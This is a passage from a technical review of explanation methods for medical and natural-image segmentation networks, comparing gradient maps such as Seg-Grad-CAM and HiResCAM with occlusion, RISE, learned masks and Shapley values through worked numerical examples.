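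In a simple example, a layer has two channels and four locations in a row, and the target area lies at location 4. The target score is 4 times channel 1's activation at location 4, minus 4 times channel 2's activation at location 3.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
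| Channel 2, gradient | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM before clipping | 6 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | −4 | 8 |

The average gradients are 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, so Seg-Grad-CAM subtracts the second channel from the first. The resulting map is brightest at location 1, which has no influence on the score. This happens because channel 1 affects the score at location 4 but is most active at location 1, and Seg-Grad-CAM gives the channel the same weight at every location.

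Multiplying each activation by its own gradient avoids the mistake. The products are zero at the two unused locations and add up to the score of 4. Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed this method, HiResCAM, for classifiers in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They proved that it marks only locations the network uses, as long as the chosen layer is the last convolutional one and is followed by a single fully connected layer. In one of their chest scans, Grad-CAM highlights the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

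Draelos and Carin also showed pairs of maps to crowd workers, who usually found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, workers chose the Grad-CAM map as the bigger one in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14%. Grad-CAM maps also outlined objects slightly better when they were turned into masks. The averaging error can thus make a heatmap look more convincing, because it spreads the colour over places with similar features, which often belong to the same object.

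In segmentation the error matters more, because users often want to explain one part of a mask. In 2023, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, objected that Seg-Grad-CAM gives a channel the same weight in the top left corner of the image as in the bottom right, wherever the target area lies. Their repair pools the gradients within small windows, enlarges the result to the original grid and multiplies it with the activations:

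$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{Up}\Big[\mathrm{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big]\odot A^k\Big).$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the two grids location by location. A window of one location gives HiResCAM, and averaging over a window as large as the grid gives Seg-Grad-CAM. In the example, averaging over windows of two locations turns channel 1's gradients into 0, 0, 2, 2 and channel 2's into 0, 0, −2, −2. The map before clipping is then 0, 0, −2, 4, without the false peak at location 1.

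Hasany and colleagues also tried taking the maximum in each window, which kept more of the image and led to higher Dice scores when they hid everything outside the map. However, taking the maximum can discard evidence against the target class before the clipping step. In the example, channel 2's gradients at locations 3 and 4 are −4 and 0, so their maximum is 0 and the −4 is lost.

Their main evidence is a visual comparison on sample images with RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image 2,000 times. Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, use the version without pooling and also argue from examples. For one wisdom tooth in a dental X-ray, their map highlights the area around that tooth, while Seg-Grad-CAM's map does not. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a network may well need to look at the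 neighbouring teeth to tell an upper right wisdom tooth from them. Draelos and Carin warn against judging explanations by their overlap with the object because a network may use something else.

### The defenders' case

Gradient maps take far less computation than the patch method. Explaining all 64 target areas of a 256 by 256 image takes one forward run and 64 partial backward passes, compared with tens of thousands of runs for the patch method. A developer can therefore make gradient maps for a whole test set, which would rarely be practical with a method that needs half an hour per map.

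Gradient maps such as Grad-CAM also avoid artificial images, because they are computed on the original image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out that altering pixels may lower a score just because the network never saw such an image in training. They could not find an experiment that separates this effect from a fault in the network or in the explanation method.

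Of the four methods Sakib and colleagues compared, the map that multiplies gradients and activations location by location changed least when they slightly disturbed the image, and it was the fastest to compute.

The claim to fine detail is only partly true, because Grad-CAM's own maps are coarse. For the classifier VGG, they have 14 by 14 cells. A U-Net that halves the image's width and height four times reduces 256 by 256 pixels to 16 by 16 cells, so each cell covers four of PdCR's patches. Seg-XRes-CAM assigns credit to cells more accurately but doesn't make them smaller. Rheude and colleagues report that their version fails when the deepest grid is too small, a common problem with 3D scans. Gradients with respect to the input pixels give full-resolution maps, but these tend to look like noise.

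Even an imprecise map can lead to a useful discovery. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, but it correctly classified only 82% of a more balanced test set. Their heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so they checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps suggested a fault that the team could confirm in the data and correct, although they did not prove on their own that the classifier relied on gender.

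### The choice of layer

Vinogradova and colleagues found that early layers give edge-like heatmaps, while layers near the end of the decoder give heatmaps that resemble the logits and the output mask. The formula explains the second observation. A U-Net ends with a 1 × 1 convolution, which computes the logit of pixel *u* as a weighted sum of the activations at that pixel, plus a constant:

$$y_u=b+\sum_k w_k A^k_u.$$

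The gradient of the summed logits is then *w*ₖ at every pixel in the target area and zero elsewhere. If the target area has |*M*| of the image's *N* pixels, the average gradient is *w*ₖ|*M*|/*N*, and before clipping the map has the value

$$\frac{|M|}{N}\sum_k w_kA^k_u=\frac{|M|}{N}\,(y_u-b).$$

At this layer, Seg-Grad-CAM only rescales the network's logits. The target area affects only the map's overall brightness, so once the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the left and right edges of a lesion receive identical explanations. Multiplying by the local gradients instead would produce the same map, cut off at the border of the target area. Neither map could show any influence from the surroundings.

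This is a problem for *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025), which sums the logits over the predicted polyp and takes the gradient of that sum with respect to the decoder's final feature maps. It presents the resulting heatmaps as showing the regions that contribute to the segmentation. If only a 1 × 1 convolution follows those feature maps, the heatmaps would be bright on the predicted polyp regardless of which part of the image led the network to find it.

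The bottleneck is a better choice, but it also has limitations. U-Net's skip connections carry detail straight from the encoder to the decoder, so some evidence bypasses the bottleneck. The proof for HiResCAM doesn't apply there either, because many layers follow. Jiang and colleagues add that deep features in segmentation networks are often diffuse, and that for HRNet the layer they chose may give no gradient response at the target area. They used each network's theoretical bottleneck throughout, so some of their poor maps may be due to that choice rather than to the use of gradients.

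Enlarging the map introduces another approximation. An activation at the bottleneck depends on a wide area of the image, but the enlarged heatmap assigns that activation's importance to the pixels at the corresponding position. If the decisive pixels lie at the edge of that area, the heatmap will highlight the wrong place.

### Negative evidence

In the four-location example, channel 2's activation at location 3 lowers the score. Removing it would raise the score from 4 to 8, yet the clipped map shows zero there. The map also shows zero at location 2, which has no effect on the score, so a reader of the heatmap can't tell evidence against the class from irrelevant content.

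Selvaraju and colleagues clip the map to show only features that support the class, and they found that unclipped maps localise objects less well. They also describe reversing the signs of the gradients to make a second map that highlights evidence against the class. This only reverses the sign of the weighted sum, so the two maps are the positive and negative halves of one signed map. Software could display both in different colours with no extra computation.

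The sign would still mean something different from PdCR's. A positive value in a Seg-Grad-CAM map marks support for a higher class logit in the target area, whether or not that class matches the annotation. Finding patches that mislead the network would require the gradient of a score that includes the annotation. A tiny change rarely moves any pixel from one class to another, so the gradient of ordinary Dice is almost always zero. Soft Dice, which is computed from probabilities, has usable gradients, and Grad-CAM works with any differentiable score. The missing sign that Jiang and colleagues criticise therefore comes from the usual way of computing these maps, which could be changed.

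### Are gradient maps correlational?

Jiang and colleagues call Seg-Grad-CAM "correlation-based". *CausalX-Net* (Prakash, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on brain tumour segmentation, makes the same criticism of Grad-CAM, integrated gradients (described below), LIME and SHAP. No usual meaning of "correlation-based" easily fits LIME and SHAP, because both alter the input and rerun the model.

The objection to calling LAM correlational applies here too. A correlation is a property of a collection of cases, while a gradient needs only one image and a network:

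$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{f(x+h)-f(x)}{h}.$$

The numerator is the effect of setting *x* to *x* + *h*, and the gradient is this effect per unit of change as *h* shrinks towards zero.

In Janzing and colleagues' two-input example, the model ignores the second input, although that input correlates perfectly with the output. The gradient for the second input is correctly zero, whereas a measure of correlation would wrongly mark it as important.

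The criticism is much more accurate for Seg-Grad-CAM's averaging. Location 1 in the example is bright because it contains the same feature as a location that matters, and this resemblance is a form of association. Vinogradova and colleagues describe their heatmap for a single pixel as mostly highlighting similar pixels of the same class. They also note that it can extend beyond the pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect that pixel's output. No change outside the receptive field can alter the pixel's prediction, so a heatmap that is bright there is wrong as a map of causes, even for infinitely small changes.

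Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each location has a causal interpretation, because the product approximates how much the score would fall if that activation were set to zero. The approximation is exact when the rest of the network is linear. Seg-XRes-CAM with a window of one location therefore estimates the effects of many interventions inside the network, each setting an activation to zero, without carrying out any of them. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the score comes to changing at a constant rate as the activation is reduced to zero.

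### When the gradient is zero but the effect is not

Sundararajan and colleagues give a function for which that assumption fails completely:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the input, but removing the input by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if a network needs one unit of evidence for a lesion and receives two, slightly more or less evidence doesn't change its output, but removing all the evidence does.

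Softmax probabilities saturate in a similar way. Suppose the lesion logit of a pixel exceeds the background logit by 6, so the lesion probability is 0.998, and a patch of surrounding skin contributes 8 to this difference. At this point the probability rises by only about 0.0025 per unit of logit difference, so the gradient predicts that removing the patch would lower the probability by 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02. Removing it would actually reduce the difference to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Grad-CAM avoids this problem by using logits, but units inside the network can still saturate.

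Integrated gradients address saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline image *x*′, often black, and the method follows the straight line from it to the real image *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\beta.$$

For the saturating function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full effect. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. You and Reyes (2022), in *Influence of contrast and texture based image modifications*, extended the method to brain tissue segmentation by summing one tissue's probabilities over all output pixels. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass per step covers the whole output. They used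 17 points on the path, spaced 1/16 apart, and kept the sign of the result. Summing over a smaller target area would explain only that area.

Every point on the path except the last is an artificial image, which the defenders wanted to avoid. The result also differs from the effect of removing one input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). The first input is smaller along the entire path, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1 and the second input nothing. Yet setting only the second input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

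*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient maps as starting from local sensitivity and argues that finding out what a model relies on requires altering the input. Selvaraju and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2016, when they judged Grad-CAM's faithfulness to the network by comparing its maps with those from occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the change in the score. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254, which was higher than for the rival methods they tested but far below the 1 that identical rankings would give.

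## The case for occlusion and learned masks

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the standard for judging their heatmaps. Occlusion tests whether one part of an image is necessary for the network's prediction when the rest remains visible. The opposite experiment tests sufficiency by hiding most of the image and looking for a small remainder that preserves the prediction. Methods with learned masks do this by using an optimiser to choose what to hide.

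### Covering one square at a time

Gipiškis (2025), in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Olga Kurasova, adapts occlusion to segmentation by sliding a square over a photograph and rerunning the network at each position. The square is grey, black or a blurred copy of what it covers. For a window *w*, a fill *a* and the annotation *Y*, the effect on Dice is

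$$\Delta_w=D\big(f(x\mid do(x_w=a)),Y\big)-D\big(f(x),Y\big).$$

Gipiškis plots only the first term. The second term is the same for every window, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking, but the map then doesn't show which windows raise Dice and which lower it. One of his maps took 294 runs with 30-by-30-pixel squares, and another took 2,752 runs with 10-by-10 squares. PdCR needs about 50,000 runs without screening.

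In most of his images, the Dice scores differed only slightly from window to window, often in the third decimal place. The size of the target area can explain this. If the network outlines a 20,000-pixel object perfectly, and covering some nearby background makes it miss 50 of those pixels, Dice falls from 1 to 0.99875. In one of PdCR's small target areas with 500 lesion pixels, missing 50 would lower Dice to 0.947, a drop about 40 times as large.

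To make the differences visible, Gipiškis stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This can mislead a reader. If Dice is 0.952 on the original image and 0.951, 0.952 and 0.954 when each of three windows is covered, the stretched values are 0, 0.33 and 1. Covering the second window has no effect, yet that window gets a third of the full brightness. A map with a range of 0.003 also looks as vivid as one with a range of 0.3. Plotting the signed differences with a labelled scale would avoid both problems.

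Gipiškis also tried scoring by the sum of the class's logits over all pixels that the network assigns to that class, and found the resulting maps more sensitive. This score depends on both the network's confidence and the area it assigns to the class, because a pixel's whole logit is dropped from the sum when the pixel changes class.

### Averaging over random masks

Covering one square at a time can't reveal how the network behaves when several parts of the image are missing. *RISE* (2018) introduced a method for classifiers that hides many parts at once, at random. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the procedure, it starts from a coarse grid and drops each cell independently with a fixed probability. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies it with the image, which blacks out the dropped cells. After many such masks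 *M*, the importance of pixel *i* is

$$a_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[s(x\odot M)\,M_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]},$$

where *s* is the score and 𝔼 stands for the average over masks. In the segmentation version that Hasany and colleagues used for comparison, the score is Dice between the prediction on the masked image and the network's original prediction, and there are 2,000 masks.

Enlarging the grid gives the masks soft edges. If every mask value were exactly 0 or 1, *a*ᵢ would simply be the mean score over the runs in which pixel *i* is visible. Call the mean over the other runs *h*ᵢ, the mean over all runs *s̄*, and the share of runs in which a pixel is visible *q*. Then *s̄* = *qa*ᵢ + (1 − *q*)*h*ᵢ, which rearranges to

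$$a_i-h_i=\frac{a_i-\bar s}{1-q}.$$

The left side is the average effect of showing the pixel rather than hiding it. Since *s̄* and *q* are the same for all pixels, a RISE map ranks pixels by this effect. But a pixel with no influence gets the value *s̄* instead of zero, so the sign is meaningful only after subtracting *s̄*.

RISE is therefore a randomised trial in which every pixel has a treatment group and a control group, and all pixels share the same runs. Neighbouring pixels usually lie in the same grid cell and disappear together, so their effects are hard to separate and the maps lose detail. Hasany and colleagues found RISE's maps coarse for this kind of network, and each took about 52 seconds to produce.

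### The smallest context that preserves a prediction

Random masks spend most of their runs on combinations of no special interest. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, instead let an optimiser search for the smallest part of the surroundings that the network needs to label an object as it did before. The search starts from an image *x*_R that shows the object and replaces everything else with a constant colour. A mask *M* with values between 0 and 1 then brings back parts of the surroundings:

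$$\tilde x_M=x\odot M+x_R\odot(1-M).$$

Whatever the mask, the object itself stays intact. The optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

$$\lambda\|M\|_1+\frac{\big\|R\odot\max\big(f_c(x)-f_c(\tilde x_M),\,0\big)\big\|_1}{\|R\|_1},$$

where *R* is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, *f*_c is the network's output for class *c*, and the double bars add up absolute values. The first term charges for every visible bit of context. The second is the average loss of confidence over the object's pixels, and it ignores pixels where confidence rises. The constant λ sets the price of context. With a high λ, the mask leaves out context that helps only a little. If the network recognises the object without any surroundings, the best mask is empty.

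For street scenes, Hoyer and colleagues optimised a mask of 16 by 32 cells in 80 steps. They kept it coarse because an optimiser that controls single pixels can find patterns that merely fool the network. Where the network correctly labelled bicycle and motorcycle riders as "rider", 22% of the important context lay on bicycles and 11% on buildings. Where it mislabelled riders as pedestrians, 10% lay on bicycles and 24% on buildings. Although each mask results from an intervention, the comparison between the two groups of riders is observational and open to confounding. For example, the mislabelled riders may simply have had fewer bicycles in view.

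In another example, the network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. The mask highlighted context that supported "horse", and when Hoyer and colleagues removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly. This shows that the surroundings caused the mistake, but not that the highlighted part was responsible, because the researchers removed the whole context. Removing only that part, and then an equally large part that the mask had left out, would have shown whether the highlighted part was responsible.

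In the cow example, the optimiser hides the misleading context along with everything irrelevant, because context that lowers confidence in a class increases the first term without reducing the second. To find what misled the network, the user has to ask for an explanation of the wrong class, "horse".

### Growing and shrinking the predicted mask

MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", is Hasany and colleagues' variation on this idea. It can also hide parts of the object, because they wanted to know whether a network needs the whole object to outline it.

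1. Take the pixels that the network assigned to the class and black out the rest of the image.
2. Run the network and compute Dice between the new prediction and the original one.
3. If Dice is 0.9 or less, extend the visible region by about three pixels in every direction and try again.
4. Once Dice exceeds 0.9, let an optimiser shrink the visible region for 100 steps.

In the last step, the optimiser minimises

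$$\frac{\lambda}{|\Omega|}\sum_{u\in\Omega}|M_u|+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(M)+1-\alpha_0D_0-\alpha_lD_l,$$

where Ω is the set of all pixels. The first term charges for visible area, and TV, the total variation, charges for differences between neighbouring mask values, which keeps the mask smooth. *D*₀ and *D*_l measure how well the background and the object match the original prediction. Hasany and colleagues give the object twice the weight of the background.

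MiSuRe takes 3.4 seconds to produce a map, compared with 52 for RISE. At RISE's speed of 26 milliseconds per run, PdCR's 50,400 runs would take about 22 minutes. Hasany and colleagues applied MiSuRe to both convolutional networks and a transformer, and they call it model-agnostic. However, its optimiser, like grid saliency's, needs gradients through the network, while occlusion and RISE need only the network's output.

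In everyday photographs, the remaining region averaged only about a fifth as many pixels as the object. For a train, it was little more than the outline. Hasany and colleagues suggest that contours matter most in natural images, while in abdominal CT scans the network needs the whole organ and more.

The outlines may also come from the masking itself. Blacking out everything except the predicted object creates a sharp edge exactly where the network predicted the object's boundary. The network may then recover the boundary from this edge, even if the image content inside provides little information about it. One could check this by filling the same cut-out with plain background and counting how many of the original object's pixels the network still marks.

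### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose a photograph shows a faint skin lesion between two surgical ink marks, one 15 pixels above the lesion and the other 60 pixels below it. The network outlines the lesion correctly if at least one mark is visible. The Dice score against its original prediction is 1.00 with one or both marks and 0.40 with neither.

Covering either mark alone changes nothing because the other is still there. An occlusion map is therefore blank at both marks, although covering them together would lower the score by 0.60. PdCR would also give zero for each mark, whether it used one fill or 500, as long as the fills contain no ink marks. It averages over many replacements for one patch, but none of them removes the other mark.

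RISE does include such cases. If each mark is visible in half of the runs, independently of the other, and the lesion is always visible, the mean score is 1.00 when the upper mark is visible and 0.70 when it isn't. Both marks score higher than plain skin, which gets the overall mean of 0.85.

A search for the smallest sufficient context should end with only one of the two marks. Grid saliency could keep either, depending on their size and how the optimisation proceeds. MiSuRe would reach the upper mark after five extensions and stop there, long before the lower one, because Dice would exceed 0.9.

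Now suppose the network needs both marks, so that Dice is 0.40 unless both are visible:

| | Either mark is enough | Both marks are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: effect of covering one mark | 0 for each | −0.60 for each |
| RISE: value at each mark (and at plain skin) | 1.00 (0.85) | 0.70 (0.55) |
| Grid saliency, ideal result | one of the marks | both marks |
| MiSuRe, ideal result | the upper mark | both marks |

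Occlusion and the learned masks agree when the network needs both marks but disagree when either one is enough. In that case, each method correctly answers a different question. A clinic that wants to know whether erasing the upper mark would spoil the outline should use occlusion, whose blank map correctly predicts no change. A developer who wants to know whether the network relies on ink at all would wrongly conclude from the same map that it doesn't.

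Definitions of the smallest sufficient region sometimes blur this distinction. *Swarm Intelligence-Guided Hybrid Transfer Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification* (Tuba, Veinovic and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a classifier as the smallest crop that preserves the prediction, which requires only sufficiency. Hasany and colleagues add that an ideal region keeps only those parts without which the network could not produce the correct segmentation. In the example, the upper mark meets this condition only when the rest of the image is black, because the network can produce the correct segmentation without it in the full photograph.

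Each mark scores zero in the occlusion map because the marks were tested one at a time. Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among its contributors, would give each mark half of the 0.60.

### Is occlusion correlational?

Jiang and colleagues criticize most earlier work on explaining segmentation for focusing on final performance or "correlation analysis". They include gradient-based and "permutation-based" methods in this criticism, and by "permutation-based" they presumably mean perturbation-based methods such as occlusion. Sakib and colleagues take the opposite view and write that masking a region and measuring the change in the output gives "a direct causal signal".

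Sakib and colleagues are right that occlusion is an intervention. It sets the content of a region to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, which is what the do-operator means. If pasting in a piece of another skin photograph counts as an intervention, pasting in a grey square does too. The formula for Δ_w is the same as PdCR's formula for the effect of a single fill.

RISE measures an association between pixel visibility and the score, which has a causal interpretation because the method randomly chooses which cells to hide. With masks of zeros and ones, *q*(*a*ᵢ − *s̄*) is exactly the covariance between the visibility of pixel *i* and the score. Similarly, the association between treatment and recovery in a drug trial has a causal interpretation because patients are randomly assigned to receive the drug.

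Jiang and colleagues also object that earlier methods implicitly treat the regions they find as fully responsible for the output. That would be a mistake, as the example of the two ink marks shows, but PdCR does not prevent it because it also changes one patch at a time.

PdCR still differs from ordinary occlusion in using realistic fills, averaging, reporting signed effects and leaving the target area intact. Some of these differences can change the map considerably, but none determines whether the method is causal.

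Realistic fills matter most where a plain fill barely alters the image or adds something conspicuous. Jiang and colleagues point out that blacking out the dark corner of a skin photograph barely changes the image, although a network might use that corner for orientation. Occlusion can therefore miss the corner's influence. Gipiškis found that a network sometimes labelled black squares on a light background as part of the object. Here occlusion can produce an influence that has little to do with the original content.

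Averaging helps when the effect depends on the fill, as in the earlier example with four unequal effects. If the effect is the same for every fill, 50 runs give the same result as one. An experimenter could also average ordinary occlusion over grey, black and blurred squares, though these three fills would be a poor sample of what skin can look like.

PdCR's effects have a sign because they are scored against the annotation. Gipiškis scores occlusion the same way, and his maps lose the sign only when he rescales the scores. PdCR's signed effects therefore differ from plain occlusion mainly in presentation. They are a real advantage over MiSuRe and grid saliency, whose masks show how much of a region to keep and can't mark it as harmful.

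Keeping the target area intact has a large effect on the map. When Gipiškis covered part of an object, the network usually returned the same outline with the covered part missing. If a 30 by 30 pixel square removes 900 pixels from a perfectly segmented object of 20,000, Dice falls by 0.023. That is about 18 times the drop from the background square in the earlier example, which removed 50 pixels. On a shared colour scale, the large values inside the object would make the effects of its surroundings hard to see, and the map would mostly show that the network leaves covered areas out of its outline.

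A study of context should therefore leave the target unchanged, as grid saliency already did in 2019. But protecting the target also makes it impossible to answer Hasany and colleagues' question of whether the network needs an object's interior or only its edge. PdCR can answer part of that question when a lesion extends beyond its square target area, because it tests the part outside the square like any other patch.

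### Distant influences

Jiang and colleagues argue that MiSuRe assumes only the pixels around a target determine the prediction, and that this is wrong for networks that combine information from distant parts of an image, such as transformers.

The algorithm relies on a somewhat weaker assumption. Its visible region grows, with no maximum size, until Dice exceeds 0.9, so if the network depends on a cue on the far side of the image, the region will eventually reach it. The optimiser can then remove the useless pixels in between. The starting region also covers every pixel of the chosen class, however far apart they are. In one of Hasany and colleagues' test datasets, each picture shows scattered clothing items, and the network must mark only the three that form a triangle. Recognising one of them depends on the other two, and all three are visible from the start.

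MiSuRe favours nearby cues when there is a choice. In the ink example, the region grows outwards from the lesion, so MiSuRe would return the upper mark even if the network relied equally on the lower one. The shrinking step can't correct this because the image is already black outside the region. The upper mark is enough for the prediction, but it doesn't show everything that influences it.

The threshold of 0.9 creates a second blind spot, because the growing step stops while Dice may still be up to 10 points below a perfect match, on a scale of 0 to 100. For skin lesions, Jiang and colleagues report that the strongest effects of single patches average about 2 to 6 points. The comparison is rough because they measured these effects in small target areas and against the annotation. Still, it suggests that MiSuRe could leave out most of the patches that PdCR colours in. A higher threshold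 would capture more of them but make the region larger.

Jiang and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to occlusion, RISE or grid saliency, which can all detect an influence anywhere in the image. Yet Jiang and colleagues compared PdCR only with MiSuRe and Seg-Grad-CAM. Grid saliency would have been a fairer comparison for distant context. Ordinary occlusion with the same patches and target area but one grey fill would have been even more informative, because it needs a fiftieth of the runs and would have shown what the other 49 fills contribute.

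## The case for measuring territories jointly

A patch-by-patch map is blank at both ink marks in the earlier example because their effect appears only when the experimenter covers them together. The experimenter can instead change several patches, or several organs, in the same run and measure their combined effect on the score.

### Why single effects don't add up

Suppose a network outlines the spleen in a CT scan, and an experimenter can replace two nearby territories, the left kidney (A) and the stomach (B). The target score is 0.90 on the intact scan, 0.90 without the kidney, 0.90 without the stomach and 0.50 without both. Each single effect is zero, but the joint effect is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. (Effects in this section are the original score minus the altered one, so positive numbers mark support.)

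Another network might need both organs, so that the score falls to 0.50 as soon as either is missing. Each single effect is then 0.40, and their sum of 0.80 is twice the joint effect. Write *v* for the target score when only the listed territories keep their content. The interaction between A and B is

$$I_{AB}=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing),$$

and the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects minus *I*. The sum is therefore correct only when the interaction is zero.

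| | Either organ is enough | Both are needed | Each adds its own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without A, or without B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Without both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of single effects | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Joint effect | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Interaction | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each organ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Redundancy of this kind probably occurs in practice. Segmentation networks sometimes outline an organ that a surgeon has removed, and *Rethinking Abdominal Organ Segmentation (RAOS) in the clinical scenario* (2024) found that these hallucinations are widespread and not limited to any particular organ. The surroundings alone can apparently trigger the label. Surgery isn't a clean intervention, though, because neighbouring organs may shift into the gap and resemble the missing one.

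Testing every pair of patches would reveal pairwise interactions, but it is rarely practical. PdCR's 1,008 patches form 507,528 pairs, which at 50 fills each means about 25 million runs, or more than seven days at 26 milliseconds per run. The main practical reason for working with territories is that they form far fewer pairs. Nine organs, for example, form only 36.

### Replacing the whole territory

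The most direct way to estimate a territory's effect is to replace all of it and rerun the network. With nine organs and 50 fills, this takes 450 runs, less than 1% of what PdCR needs without screening. The result includes every interaction between patches inside the territory. It misses interactions with the rest of the image, so it would still give zero for both the kidney and the stomach in the redundant case.

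Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed whole objects from everyday photographs and measured how the segmentation of the other classes changed, using intersection over union (IoU), a measure related to Dice. They cut each object out along its human-drawn outline and used a second network to fill the hole. For each pair of classes, they calculated the share of images in which removing an object of one class changed the other's IoU by at least a set threshold. They could remove objects from 90 categories and measured the effects on 140, but they excluded objects that filled 30% or more of the image because the second network filled large holes poorly.

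They found that the segmentation of roads and sidewalks depended heavily on cars. In one example, removing a car led the network to mark a sidewalk where there was none. Unedited photographs show a consistent pattern, with the network's score for sidewalks at 0.67 in 258 images with cars and 0.40 in 149 images without. Other differences between the two sets of images could explain that gap, so the causal claim rests on the removals. However, the count ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't show whether the cars had made the segmentation more or less accurate.

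A large territory creates a problem that a single patch hardly has. Replacing a whole organ alters so much of the image that the network may react to the disturbance itself. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) deals with this by subtracting the effect of a control region. The model it examines estimates the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that a heart chamber pumps out with each beat, from ultrasound video. If EF₀ is the original estimate, the corrected effect is

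$$u=|EF_{abl}-EF_0|-|EF_{ctl}-EF_0|,$$

where the first term comes from replacing the chamber and the second from replacing an equally large area elsewhere. If the estimate moves by 9 points in the first case and 6 in the second, only 3 points count as the effect of the chamber.

The same correction would suit segmentation, with two changes. The control region should be about as far from the target area as the territory is, since nearby changes usually have larger effects. The formula should also use signed effects instead of absolute values. If replacing the chamber raises the estimate by 9 points and replacing the control lowers it by 6, the formula with absolute values gives 3, although the two results are 15 points apart.

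Whole-organ replacement can also distinguish models that look equally good on intact scans. *ORGANIC3D* (2026), a study of models that link CT scans to text, erased the relevant organ and measured the drop in AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a scan with a finding above one without it. On one dataset, erasing the organ lowered AUROC by 13.5 points before the model received extra training to tie findings to their organs and by 28.5 points afterwards, while accuracy on intact scans stayed about the same. Before that training, the model had evidently relied more on content outside the organ.

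### Adding or averaging patch effects

An experimenter who already has a patch map can estimate a territory's effect without further runs by summing or averaging the effects of its patches. The sum estimates the territory's total effect and the mean gives its effect per patch, so the two can rank territories differently. A territory of 4 patches with effects of 0.01 each has a sum of 0.04 and a mean of 0.01, while one of 100 patches with effects of 0.002 each has a sum of 0.20 and a mean of 0.002. A table of means would rank the smaller territory first, which is the wrong order for finding which organ the network depends on more.

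Both versions assume that patches don't interact, which is doubtful within an organ. Neighbouring patches of liver look much alike. If a quarter of the liver is enough for the network to recognise it, replacing any single patch has no effect, and the single-patch effects sum to zero however many patches are tested.

PdCR's screening makes the sum even less reliable, because Jiang and colleagues set the effect of every patch that fails it to zero. Suppose each of 100 patches lowers Dice by 0.01 with every fill, which is below the screening threshold of 0.02. The true sum is 1.00, but PdCR's sum would be zero.

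Jiang and colleagues argue for changing one patch at a time. Altering all of an image's surroundings at once, they say, destroys its structure and makes the network behave abnormally, so the result is unrealistic and uninformative. This is a fair objection to blanking everything outside the target area, but it is much weaker against replacing one organ out of nine, and it doesn't remove the redundancy problem. An experimenter has to choose between small changes that can miss joint effects and large ones that may produce images unlike those the network was trained on.

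### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a group among its players. Here the players are territories and the winnings are the target score. A coalition is the set of territories that keep their content in a given run. For *M* territories, the value of territory *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

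where the sum runs over all coalitions *S* that don't contain *i*. This is the same as restoring the territories one at a time to an image that has lost them all, noting how much the score rises when *i* comes back, and averaging over every possible order.

In the redundant case, the kidney and stomach can return in either order. If the kidney returns first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90, and the stomach then adds nothing. If the stomach returns first, it adds 0.40 and the kidney adds nothing. Each organ's average is 0.20. The values always add up to the joint effect of all the territories, here 0.40, so redundant evidence no longer disappears from the map.

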